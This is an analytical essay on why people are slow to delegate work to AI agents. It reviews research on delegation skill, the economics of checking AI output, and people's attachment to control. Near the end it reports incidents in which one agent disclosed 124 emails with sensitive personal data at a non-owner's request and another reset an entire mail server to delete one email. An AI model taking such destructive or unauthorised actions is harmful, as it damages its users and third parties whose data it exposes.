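Mollick's main example is an experimental class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students had four days to create a start-up. Most were in the executive MBA programme, a business degree for working professionals, and they included doctors and managers. Few had written code before. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, and used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for market research, pitches and financial models.

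Mollick estimates that the students got ten times as far towards a real start-up as students did in a full semester before AI. Most prototypes had a working core feature, though only a couple were fully operational. Mollick has taught entrepreneurship for fifteen years, so his estimate deserves some weight. His explanation is that the students had spent years learning to scope problems, define deliverables and notice when a financial model or a medical report was wrong.

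The class's results don't establish that explanation. An executive MBA programme selects ambitious people, and the class had no comparison group of people who had never managed anyone. Mollick compares the students with earlier classes that lacked the tools, so his estimate doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the students' experience. Beginners might have got nearly as far with the same agents.

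A further problem is that subject knowledge is hard to separate from skill at delegating. A doctor who spots a faulty medical report is using medical training, and Mollick says elsewhere in the essay that subject expertise improves instructions, evaluation and correction. A better test would give the same tools to experienced nurses who have never supervised anyone and to ward managers with similar clinical experience.

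### How many people supervise anyone

Official figures support the claim that few people manage others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that 17.3% of US civilian workers in 2024 had jobs that required them to supervise others. The share is lower in the office jobs where agents could do much of the work. The Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) put the 2023 share at 8.6% in office and administrative support and 1.4% among customer service representatives.

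Surveys of workers produce a higher number. CivicScience reports that a third of American workers manage others, though some may be counting mentoring a trainee or running a project, which their job doesn't formally require. Both figures are snapshots, so the share who have *ever* supervised someone must be larger. However, a shop supervisor who assigns staff to checkouts may never have written a brief. The premise is roughly right for formal supervision at any one time, but these figures don't show how many people have practised delegating.

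### What happened when people could hire human assistants

If people struggle with agents because they have had little practice delegating, they should also struggle with human assistants, who have the judgement and common sense that agents lack. Several companies have come close to testing this. In 2015 Facebook introduced M, an assistant in its Messenger app that relied heavily on human staff. Fortune (2015) named Magic and Operator as competitors that also used people to book flights and restaurants.

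M reached only about 2,000 people in California, according to Quartz, and Facebook closed it in January 2018. Social Media Today recounts that when the journalist Casey Newton told Mark Zuckerberg he had found limited use for M, Zuckerberg said other users' experience was similar. That fits Chopra's point that people don't think of things to delegate. But M was also expensive to run, and Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Virtual Assistant M* gives this as the reason it stayed small. Facebook never properly tested demand among a wider public.

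Fin, founded in the same year by Sam Lessin and Andrew Kortina, is harder to reconcile with the skill view. Its few thousand customers were mostly founders and investors with more money than time, so many of them had presumably managed people. They particularly liked recurring tasks, such as sending flowers to their mother once a month, which they had to explain only once. Often they could just say "buy me X" into a microphone, because Fin stored their preferences. To send flowers to Kara, for example, Fin needed to know who Kara was, where she lived, what she was allergic to and how much the customer wanted to spend. Once Fin had those answers on file, the customer didn't need to be good at writing briefs.

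Fin closed its assistant service because it couldn't expand with good margins and quality. In *The Lessons of Fin for This Generation of ‘AI Assistants’*, Lessin blames the liability that comes with acting for someone else, and none of the problems he describes comes from poor briefing. Customers held Fin responsible when a restaurant or a driver let them down, and refunds on flights and hotels were expensive. They also thought they could have done the job better or faster themselves whenever the service fell short, even when they were plainly wrong.

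Athena has lasted longer. Its founder, Swanson, runs the company of 4,000 people, according to *How the Best CEOs Delegate* (Swanson and Torenberg, 2025). Athena gives each client a dedicated assistant for about $3,000 a month and teaches clients to delegate, because not knowing how was "clearly a barrier for lots of people". In an interview with Jorgenson, *Designing An Ideal Life, Founding Thumbtack, 10x Delegation*, Swanson describes a "J-curve", in which a person does the task faster and better than the assistant the first time but not the hundredth. Swanson also says the best assistants work for the clients who delegate best. But Swanson is selling the service, and an excellent assistant could make any client look like a good delegator. Still, Athena has a commercial reason to know why clients fail, and it chose to spend money on teaching them.

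*Delegation Expansion and Systems Thinking Skill Building* explains that Levels, one of Athena's customers, paid for the assistants and encouraged everyone to use them. In July 2022 its leaders felt short of time, yet some had fewer than five ongoing delegations. *Delegation Project Retro* (Sonja, 2022) describes a plan to coach them one to one, on the theory that someone who reaches about ten delegations sees the value and has formed the habit.

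Athena and Levels are the best evidence that people have to learn to delegate, even when the helper is human and somebody else pays. They also cast doubt on the idea that managers have already learned this, since Athena began with start-up founders and Levels was coaching its own leadership team. Reluctance may also be part of the problem. In Levels' *Executive Assistants and Why They Are a Force Multiplier for Our Team*, Corcos says that giving up tasks feels to many people like scrimping on work.

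### What should follow if the view is right

If managing people trains someone to use agents, managers should adopt agents sooner than colleagues who do similar work but supervise nobody, and more of the work they delegate to agents should be usable. Experiments can test directly whether the skill transfers. Given the experience of Athena and Levels, the number of tasks a person regularly hands to others may predict success with agents better than a job title does.

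Software engineers' lead in adopting agents doesn't refute the view, because Chopra also likens using an agent to programming in natural language. But if programmers acquired the skill without managing anyone, the shortage is of people who can specify and check work, and managing others is only one way to learn to do that.

Teaching people to delegate should increase their use of agents even if the models and their prices stay the same. According to Swanson, the teaching would have to continue past the first few tasks, because those are the ones that go badly. Teaching should do little for short personal errands, where Chopra's own tally shows a loss even for a competent delegator.

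Practice with AI seems to help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports on a million conversations from February 2026, in which people who had used Claude for longer got better results. If that is mostly because people learn, and not because disappointed users leave, then people can learn the skill by working with agents, and a shortage of managers would delay adoption only briefly, given that Mollick's students needed four days.

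## The view that checking the work is the main obstacle

A person can brief an agent well and still not know whether to trust the result. On this view, agents have made work easy to produce, but checking that it is right is still hard, so how much anyone can usefully delegate depends on the time and skill available for checking. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray reports that AI has spread first where people can check results quickly, as with summaries, images and code. That would explain why software leads in adoption, since programmers can test an agent's code by running it.

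### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the argument into an economic model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) In the model every task has a cost to automate and a cost to check:

*cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)*

*cost to check = checker's wage × delay before the truth emerges ÷ checker's experience*

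The cost to automate keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost to check depends on people and on how long mistakes take to appear. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital firm may wait years to learn whether it invested well. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the result is known. Experts can shorten the wait because they can often foresee how a plan will turn out, but they are scarce. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but charges three times the rate, the check costs 50% more.

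A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend on safety. Agents can safely take over tasks that meet both conditions, such as writing short pieces of code. Corporate strategy may become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check, a combination the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone". People keep the tasks that are expensive to automate, whether they are easy to check, like a plumber's repair, or hard to check, like advice to a friend.

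The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power grows faster than human experience. Automation may even reduce experience, since junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks agents now take over.

A negative gap can be falsely reassuring, though. Suppose agents can cheaply do six tasks in ten and people can afford to check seven, so the gap is slightly negative. If only four tasks are in both groups, agents are still doing two that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger comes from those unchecked tasks.

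Their formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow work. Reviewers aren't paid for every hour between approving a business plan and learning whether it succeeded, and they can test the plan's assumptions on the day it arrives. It takes just as long to learn whether a human strategist's plan works, and firms have long bought such plans on the strength of the strategist's record. An agent, however, has no career to lose if its plan fails. It can also produce far more plans than a manager can read, which is the problem Catalini and colleagues emphasize most.

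Checking a result is easier than understanding how the agent reached it. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, so the result of a very complex task can still be easy to check.

Firms could cut the cost of checking by having one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues accept that this would be almost free, but warn that a checker built like the agent will tend to miss the same errors, making the firm more confident without improving the work. They assume this effect is large but do not estimate it. Its size matters because a checker that shares only half of an agent's blind spots may still catch errors in the other half.

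Expensive checking need not slow adoption, because firms in this model often deploy agents without checking their work. They keep the savings while other people bear part of the losses. The smaller the share of the harm a firm bears, the less it spends on checking, and a firm that bears none of the harm spends nothing. The same conflict can arise inside a firm, between an employee who delegates work to an agent and an employer who pays for the mistakes.

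### A worker's choice, step by step

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that conflict one task at a time. A worker either does the task by hand or delegates it to AI and decides how much effort to put into checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch. Otherwise, the worker keeps the AI's version. The employer cares about the outcome but does not control how the worker reaches it.

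Workers differ in efficiency, meaning how little effort they need to do the task by hand, and in checking ability, meaning how likely they are to catch an error for a given effort. The paper's default example measures both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. For a worker with efficiency 0.5, doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, in the same arbitrary units used to value outcomes. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure −6, a difference of 14. For the employer, the values are 14 and −12, a difference of 26. Only 30% of the worker's effort counts against the employer's payoff.

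Let *s* be the effort spent on checking and *q* the probability that the check catches an error. Delegating changes the probability of success by

*0.65 + (0.35 × q × 0.75) − 0.75 = 0.2625q − 0.1*

The AI gets the task right 65% of the time. In the other 35% of cases, the worker catches the error with probability *q*, and the second attempt succeeds three times in four. Delegating also saves the effort of doing the task, minus the effort of checking and redoing:

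*2.5 − s − (0.35 × q × 2.5) = 2.5 − s − 0.875q*

The worker's gain is 14 times the change in the probability of success, plus the effort saved. The employer's gain is 26 times the same change, plus 30% of the effort saved. Those sums simplify to

*worker's gain = 2.8q − s + 1.1*

*employer's gain = 6.5625q − 0.3s − 1.85*

Without a check, *q* and *s* are both zero, so the worker saves 2.5 by avoiding the work and loses 1.4 from the extra failures, a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 from the same failures and recovers only 0.75, a net loss of 1.85.

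The worker checks only if a little effort catches enough errors. The example uses the formula *q = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as)*, where *a* is checking ability and *s* is effort, so each extra unit of effort catches fewer errors than the one before. Starting from zero effort, *q* rises at a rate of 2*a* per unit. This raises the worker's payoff by 5.6*a* per unit, while the effort itself lowers it by 1. A worker whose ability is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, therefore does best by checking nothing. Such a worker isn't careless or too trusting, and knows that the AI fails 35% of the time.

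A worker with ability 1 keeps checking until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. That happens when (1 + 2s)² equals 5.6, so the worker spends 0.68 and catches 58% of errors. Tasks now succeed 80% of the time, more often than the worker or the AI would manage alone. Applying the same calculation to other abilities gives these results:

| Checking ability | Effort spent checking | Errors caught | Tasks that succeed | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
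|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

The employer breaks even on giving a worker AI when the worker's checking ability is about 0.37. A worker with an ability of 0.3 does check, spending about a fifth of the effort that the whole task would have taken, but the employer would still be better off if the worker had no AI. As ability rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of errors caught rises from 40% to 58%, while the effort spent checking barely changes.

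Much of the conflict comes from assuming that the AI is less reliable than the worker. With the other numbers unchanged, unchecked delegation benefits the worker and harms the employer only if the AI succeeds between 57% and 72% of the time. Below that range neither gains, and above it both do. Recent test results fall on both sides of the range. GPT‑5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval's office tasks, while Fable 5's acceptance rate on freelance projects was 15.8%. Neither figure measures success as the model defines it, and the model's numbers are illustrative, so the comparison is only a rough guide to where the conflict might arise.

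### Sudden switches and gradual changes

Workers in the model may delegate any fraction of their tasks, but they always choose all or none, because each delegated task brings a given worker the same gain. For a worker who doesn't check, that gain is the effort of doing the task by hand minus 1.4. It is zero at an efficiency of 0.72, so a worker at 0.71 delegates everything and a worker at 0.73 delegates nothing. Both workers are almost indifferent between delegating and not, but the employer loses about 2.2 on every task that the slower one delegates.

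Checking effort can change more gradually. For a worker with efficiency 0.5, it rises smoothly from zero once ability passes 0.18. For very efficient workers it jumps, because delegating is worthwhile only with a careful check. A worker with efficiency 0.9 does everything by hand until ability reaches 0.59, then delegates everything and puts an effort of 0.87 into each check.

In the same model, workers can delegate too little. Take a worker with efficiency 0.9 and checking ability 0.5. Doing the task by hand takes this worker only 0.5 in effort, so delegating can save little. If the worker delegated and checked carefully, more tasks would succeed and the employer would gain about 0.44. But the worker would lose 0.14, and so keeps doing the task by hand. An employer might see this as resistance to AI, but the worker is avoiding extra work that would benefit someone else.

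Improvements can also leave the employer worse off near these switching points. Suppose training raises the checking ability of a worker with efficiency 0.75 from 0.24 to 0.26. Delegating is now just worthwhile for the worker, who starts delegating everything and catches 23% of errors, and the employer loses about 0.86 per task. A better AI can have a similar effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker with efficiency 0.8 switches from working by hand to delegating without checking, which leaves the employer 1.0 worse off per task.

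We shouldn't expect such abrupt changes in adoption statistics. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, workers chose differently for easy and hard tasks, and the averages changed gradually. The mix of abilities across a whole workforce would smooth the averages further.

### Checks that rarely find anything

As AI becomes more reliable, each check is less likely to find an error, so workers have less reason to check. At efficiency 0.5, the minimum ability at which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.18 when the AI succeeds 65% of the time to 0.63 when it succeeds 90%. Above a success rate of about 94%, even the best checker in the example checks nothing.

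The loss from neglected checking may be small. When the AI succeeds 95% of the time, delegating without checking gains the employer 5.95 over doing the work by hand. Ideal checking by a worker of ability 1 would add only 0.34. If a failure cost the employer 120 instead of 12, checking would add about 3. Neglected checking therefore matters most where errors are rare and very expensive.

An employer might try to restore checking by paying for correct results. However, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that it affects every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the results. With a fixed payment per correct answer, the required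 pay grows at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate. Other accuracy-based rules may slow this growth but cannot stop it.

In the simplest version of their model, the share of errors a worker catches equals the effort spent, and effort *e* costs *e*²/2. To get workers to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI errs one time in ten, and 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. Most of that money is paid for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

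Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus to workers who correct them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each correction earns 10, workers again catch half of the errors, however reliable the AI is, and the average bonus is 0.25 per task. This could work well for labelling thousands of images, where the employer can prepare some answers in advance and disguise the planted mistakes. Planting errors would be much harder in a report that an agent writes once. The proof also excludes negative payments, such as fines, which real employers can partly imitate by dismissing people.

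Employers can reward the checking itself if they can observe it. Huang and colleagues add a payment of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort. For the worker with efficiency 0.5 and ability 0.3, this raises effort from 0.49 to 0.75 and cuts the employer's loss from 0.50 to 0.19 after paying the reward. But effort is hard to observe, since someone can keep a document open for an hour without reading it.

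AI can weaken the incentive to work carefully in another way. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) argues that AI reduces the effort needed for satisfactory work more than the effort needed for excellent work, so employers must pay more to keep effort high.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Workers in the basic model know the AI's exact success rate, which few real users do. Huang and colleagues test what happens if workers believe it is 70% or 60% when it is 65%. For those who don't check, this five-point mistake moves the efficiency at which delegation stops from 0.72 to 0.86 or 0.58. Overconfidence increases harmful delegation, while excessive caution prevents some good delegation along with the bad. The test assumes the same mistake on every task, but a user who overrates an agent on tax questions and underrates it on spreadsheets would make both kinds of error.

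The effort of redoing failed work from scratch matters little here. Huang and colleagues reduced that effort by a fifth and found almost no change. Even if repairs took no effort, the ability at which checking becomes worthwhile would fall only from 0.18 to 0.14. Easier repairs made a large difference in the break-even formula for delegation because that formula counts only hours, whereas here the worker has much more at stake in the outcome than in the effort.

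A less visible assumption, that workers can check the AI's output but never their own, favours the AI. Suppose a worker with efficiency 0.5 and ability 1 could also check manual work and catch errors in it just as easily. The employer would then gain 2.19 from checked manual work, compared with 1.73 from checked delegation. Part of AI's apparent benefit therefore comes from checking. People may be worse at spotting their own mistakes, which would reduce the gain from checked manual work, but many offices already have colleagues review each other's work.

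The model covers a single task, so it leaves out reputation. In practice, someone who keeps submitting bad work loses trust, promotions or the job, which makes the loss from failure larger. With ability 0.1 and efficiency 0.5, a worker would start checking once that loss exceeded about 14, compared with 6 in the example. Reputation could raise the loss that far for a lawyer who signs a contract. Reputation has less effect when an error surfaces years later or when nobody can tell who made it.

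Automated checks could change the results most. The model includes only human effort, but a programmer's tests catch errors with almost none. If tests that took no human effort caught half of the AI's errors, and the worker with efficiency 0.5 redid those tasks, the employer's loss of 1.85 would become a gain of 1.43 without any human checking. The employer would break even if tests caught 28% of errors. Tests also leave fewer errors for people to find, so if they caught half, the minimum ability at which human checking is worthwhile would double to 0.36. These results support the idea that software leads in adoption because its output is easy to test, as long as the tests catch the errors that matter.

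Checking ability is fixed in the model, but people can lose it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skills, if they learn only when the AI fails. When skills build and fade at equal rates, that share is 67% if the AI fails half the time and 91% if it fails one time in ten. The paper's estimate for radiology is above 90%. The share still rises as the AI becomes more reliable if people also learn from checking correct answers, as long as they learn less from this than from diagnosing failures. A firm that strictly applied the formula would give up most of the savings from delegation, so it would need good evidence that the skill is worth preserving.

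Huang and colleagues also add a limit on each worker's time to their model. With a limit of 0.6, anyone whose efficiency is below 0.88 can't do the whole task by hand, and some people who would have worked manually delegate without checking. Adding a small cost that rises with the share of work delegated has a milder effect, and leads some workers to delegate only part of their tasks. Allowing several rounds of checking, or grading work on a scale instead of as right or wrong, doesn't change the model's structure.

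### One radiologist's data

Huang and colleagues show how the model could use real data by applying it to a set of chest X-ray diagnoses in which clinicians read the same cases with and without AI. They use one clinician's results on 38 cases, and count a case as a success only if all 14 diagnoses match those of an expert panel. The clinician alone succeeded on 44.7% of cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with AI on 39.5%. From these results they estimate an efficiency of 0.34 and a checking ability of 0.11, and conclude that this clinician should work without AI.

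The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases. The clinician with AI therefore did better than the AI alone by one case, and the estimate that the clinician catches 9% of the AI's errors depends on that case. The time saving is also uncertain. The clinician took longer with AI than without, and Huang and colleagues get a shorter time by subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the computer interface. They also leave out cases in which clinicians overruled a correct AI answer, because their model doesn't account for false alarms. Those cases made up 4.9% of the total, and unnecessary corrections can also do harm in medicine.

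Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a test of the model, which is fair. To test the model, researchers would let many clinicians choose when to use the AI, then see whether those who are poor at checking its work delegate more of the tasks that their employers would rather they did by hand.

### When the person delegating bears the loss

Employees in the model often delegate too much, so the model can't by itself explain why people use agents so little. It better explains low use among people who work for themselves. Suppose the worker with efficiency 0.5 owns the business, and so faces the employer's stakes of 14 and 12 but also has to put in all the effort. With a checking ability of 0.1, this owner works by hand, whereas an employee with the same abilities delegates everything and checks none of it. Owners start to delegate when their checking ability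 reaches about 0.11, and they always check the work they delegate.

The same reasoning applies to private life, where people bear the consequences of a wrong tax return or a badly chosen insurance policy themselves. Those who can't judge such work have good reason to keep doing it or to hire a professional who accepts responsibility. If difficulty checking the work is what holds them back, an agent that showed the source of each figure in a tax return should attract even people who have never learned to delegate.

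Difficulty checking the work can't explain why people still book their own restaurant tables, because anyone can read a confirmation and see whether the date is right.

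## The view that people are reluctant to give up control

Some people may prefer to do a job themselves even if they could easily brief an agent and check its work, and even if they believe it would do the job well. If such people are common, teaching people to delegate and making checks quicker would do little to increase adoption. But it is hard to tell whether someone refuses to delegate because they dislike handing over decisions or because they fear the agent will make mistakes.

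### Founders who rate AI highly but want a person involved

Technology founders should be among the easiest people to persuade to delegate work to AI. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups for *Delegating to AI* (2026). Two-thirds of the start-ups sold something with generative AI in it. Founders who used AI said that without it they would need 55% more employees, on average, to produce the same work, but the median was 17%, and about 30% said they would need no extra employees. The average was 91% among founders who had formally built AI into their firm's workflows and 24% where staff used it informally, though firms that benefit more may also be more likely to integrate it.

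Colaiacovo and Koning then asked founders how often AI could handle customer-service enquiries as well as a skilled person, and how likely they would be to give that work to a human, to AI or to both together. The average likelihood was 74% for a human working with AI, 42% for a human alone and 39% for AI alone. They also randomly assigned founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic evidence about AI in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic evidence, the optimistic evidence raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about five percentage points and their willingness to leave the work to AI alone by about four.

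Founders' willingness to let AI work alone rose four points for every five-point rise in their belief in its performance, a strong response which suggests they were open to evidence. However, these beliefs explained less than half of the differences in willingness between founders. Among those who thought AI matched a skilled human on about half of enquiries, some were far more willing than others to let it work alone.

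Some of the rest must be noise rather than a taste for control, since a percentage given in a survey is a rough measure of what someone believes. Founders also differ in how much harm a wrong answer would do them. Suppose an enquiry takes ten minutes by hand and AI, working unchecked, gets one in ten wrong. If a wrong answer sets a founder back an hour in apologies, delegating saves four minutes per enquiry on average. If it sets them back five hours because the customer may leave, delegating loses twenty minutes. Two founders could therefore agree about how reliable the AI is and still make opposite choices, without either being attached to control.

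Founders' preference for a human working with AI is also ambiguous. They may want to keep a person in charge, or they may expect the two to give better answers together than alone.

### What people pay to keep a decision

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the cost of a bad result and see whether people still keep control of decisions. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) did this in *The Lure of Authority* with a card game played for money, mostly by students in Zurich. Two players, here called the manager and the employee, must choose one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, 33 pay nothing, and the other two are the manager's favourite and the employee's favourite.

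The manager starts with the right to choose a card and may hand it to the employee, but cannot take it back. Each player then buys a chance of learning where all the cards are. A 50% chance costs 6.25 points and certainty costs 25. The player without the right to choose can recommend a card, and the player with that right does best to follow the recommendation if they have learned nothing themselves.

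In the version that most favours delegation, the manager earns 40 points from the manager's favourite and 35 from the employee's. The employee earns 20 and 40. Giving up the choice therefore costs the manager little, and it gives the employee a good reason to search harder. If both players care only about money, a manager who keeps control buys a 45% chance of finding the cards, while the employee buys 35%. The manager can expect to earn

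*10 + (0.45 × 30) + (0.55 × 0.35 × 25) − 5.06 = 23.25*

where 30 and 25 are what the two favourites pay above the safe card, and 5.06 is the cost of searching. If the manager delegates, the employee buys a 55% chance and the manager only 25%, which gives the manager

*10 + (0.55 × 25) + (0.45 × 0.25 × 30) − 1.56 = 25.56*

In theory, delegating earns managers about 10% more, so every manager playing for money should do it. But managers delegated only 42.7% of the time, and 40% of them never did so in ten rounds. The difference in earnings was also larger than the theory predicted, at 26.6 points a round for managers who delegated and 18.4 for those who kept control. In a second version, where each player earned 35 points from the other's favourite option, managers delegated 35.5% of the time, and those who did earned 30% more.

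Part of that difference in earnings could reflect differences between the people who delegated and those who didn't. The managers' own beliefs are better evidence. Fehr and colleagues asked them how hard they expected the employee to search, then calculated what delegating would have earned if those expectations were right. In the version that most favoured delegation, 92% of the decisions to keep control would have cost the manager money by this estimate, assuming the manager searched a sensible amount after delegating. The figure was still 75% if the manager didn't search. More practice helped only somewhat. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, managers delegated 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

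Managers particularly disliked being overruled. Some managers who had delegated found the cards and recommended one, but the employee picked the other. These managers were less likely to delegate in the next round than managers who had earned the same amount without finding anything. Players rated being overruled 4.59 out of seven, and earning the same amount without finding anything 5.97. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people hold on to decisions partly to avoid regretting giving them away.

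This reluctance has appeared in more than one game. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to measure how much people value making a decision beyond what it earns them, and found that the large majority of subjects placed some extra value on it. Later experiments in France and Japan, described in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), compared three possible motives: power, independence from others, and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. Someone who likes to rely on their own efforts may be as unwilling to depend on a program as on a colleague, whereas a desire for power over other people would have little bearing on software.

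Unlike the employee in the game, who wanted a different card, an agent has no favourite restaurant of its own. In ordinary use, a person can also throw away an agent's draft, but the manager couldn't take the decision back. The game is closer to letting an agent send emails, make payments or delete files, which can be hard to undo. Most respondents to Stack Overflow's April poll were similarly unwilling to let agents change systems without approval.

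### Advice is more popular than delegation

People show a similar preference when the helper is an AI model. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. They swapped coloured chips, and each player knew only what the colours were worth to them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. An "Advisor" suggested an offer, a "Coach" commented on the player's own offer, and a "Delegate" made the offer itself. Players could decline the help on any turn.

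The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the Delegate of only 19%. Yet only groups with the Delegate earned significantly more than they did without AI. In all three games, the model's offers created more value for the group than the players' own, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter". The Delegate did better because its offers went through unaltered.

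Players seem to have given up earnings to keep control, but it isn't clear how much each one gave up. The evidence that delegating raised a player's *own* earnings was only suggestive, and much of the benefit went to others in the group. Opponents who weren't using the AI gained 21.6%. Someone who preferred the Advisor may have given up very little of their own earnings, much like the efficient worker in Huang and colleagues' model who keeps doing tasks by hand. Zhu and colleagues also chose a game at which their model beats people, and they caution that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

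Outside the laboratory, how much control people want depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, money and health. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than professional work or anything to do with physical or mental health. When answering in their own words, many said they wanted AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

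People who trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money wanted more automation. Those who feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less, even after the researchers controlled for trust. Privacy concerns had no separate effect. Participants were answering about imagined situations, and some of the measures overlap heavily, since wanting AI to lead a task is nearly the same as wanting to automate it. The fulfilment result is still informative because it doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes, since a person who enjoys planning a holiday loses that pleasure even if the agent plans it perfectly.

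The same answers are evidence against the idea that people seldom use agents for personal errands because they are reluctant to give up control. Travel was among the areas that respondents were most willing to hand over. If few people let an agent book their trips, it is more likely because doing so saves little time than because they want to keep control.

Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US professions. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. But the workers may have been thinking about their jobs as well as what the technology required.

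### Willingness can grow or shrink with use

People who are reluctant to delegate because they expect bad results should become less so as they see good ones, but only if they let the agent do some of the work. A study in *MIS Quarterly* followed 875 store managers who could delegate decisions to an AI system. Each manager's willingness to delegate couldn't be observed directly, so the study inferred it from their series of choices, using a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. Managers who recognized what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role.

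The study describes this as a feedback loop. Managers judge the AI by its performance, that judgement affects how much they delegate, and what they delegate affects how they judge it next. Two managers with slightly different first impressions could therefore end up delegating very different amounts of work. The result is consistent with experienced users of Claude Code turning on automatic approval more often, but it also suggests why a user with a poor first experience may never come to delegate that much.

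Managers who were highly willing to rely on the AI tended to outperform the others. This doesn't prove the others were wrong to hold back, because able managers may see sooner where the AI helps, and the AI may work better in some shops. But if early impressions matter this much, part of what looks like people's fixed attachment to control is a belief about the AI that they no longer test.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

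Users also have a good reason to keep control. When an agent makes a mistake, they bear the consequences and have nobody to discipline. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues compare this with American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and estate agents. Under that law, the client bears the consequences of what a representative does within the authority given. In return, the representative owes the client loyalty, honesty about relevant facts, care and obedience, and must pay for harm caused by breaking those duties.

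The threat of having to pay damages keeps human representatives careful, because they have savings, a reputation and future income to lose. An AI agent has none of these. A user can stop using it but can't sue it, and the prospect of being replaced doesn't make it more careful. The user could try to sue a company instead, but Cheong and colleagues explain that one firm may train the model, another host it and a third build the product around it, which makes it hard to prove whose decision caused the harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to help by making producers strictly liable for defects and easing the burden of proof.

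Two incidents that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026 show what users have to fear. One agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive details, including Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records, at the request of someone other than its owner. Much of the harm would fall on people who had not delegated anything to the agent, and checking its work later could not make the emails private again. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

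Deleting an email takes perhaps ten seconds by hand. If restoring a server takes two working days, delegating the deletion saves time only if the agent breaks the server less than once in 5,760 attempts, even when briefing and checking take no time. No ordinary user can establish that from experience, since a hundred deletions without trouble would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Caution is reasonable when the user cannot measure the risk, but it is usually better to let the agent delete the email and deny it access to the server's settings.

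Delegation can become worthwhile when someone else bears part of the loss from errors. In the one-hour office task, the brief takes five minutes and a half-hour check catches four errors in five. If the agent succeeds 84.9% of the time and each missed error loses 20 hours, delegating loses about 18 minutes per task on average. If a contractor of the same ability charged nothing extra and covered three-quarters of the loss from missed errors, delegating would save nearly nine minutes. Fin's customers had some of this protection.

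Some firms try to make agents more acceptable by presenting them as colleagues. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested the effect with managers in finance and human resources, as Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told them that the documents came from an AI tool, a human team member called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Across all 813 reliable responses, the label made no statistically significant difference.

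The label did make a difference among managers whose organizations already had AI "employees". In that group, reviews of Alex-3's documents were about 16% worse than reviews of the AI tool's. The managers also relied more on further review by others and put more of the responsibility on the AI. Krass mentions an organization whose staff ask why "Kevin" made a mistake when their agent errs. About 23% of the managers originally surveyed worked in organizations that listed AI agents on a chart of staff or workflows. If the share was similar among those who finished, only about 60 managers in this group saw each label, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

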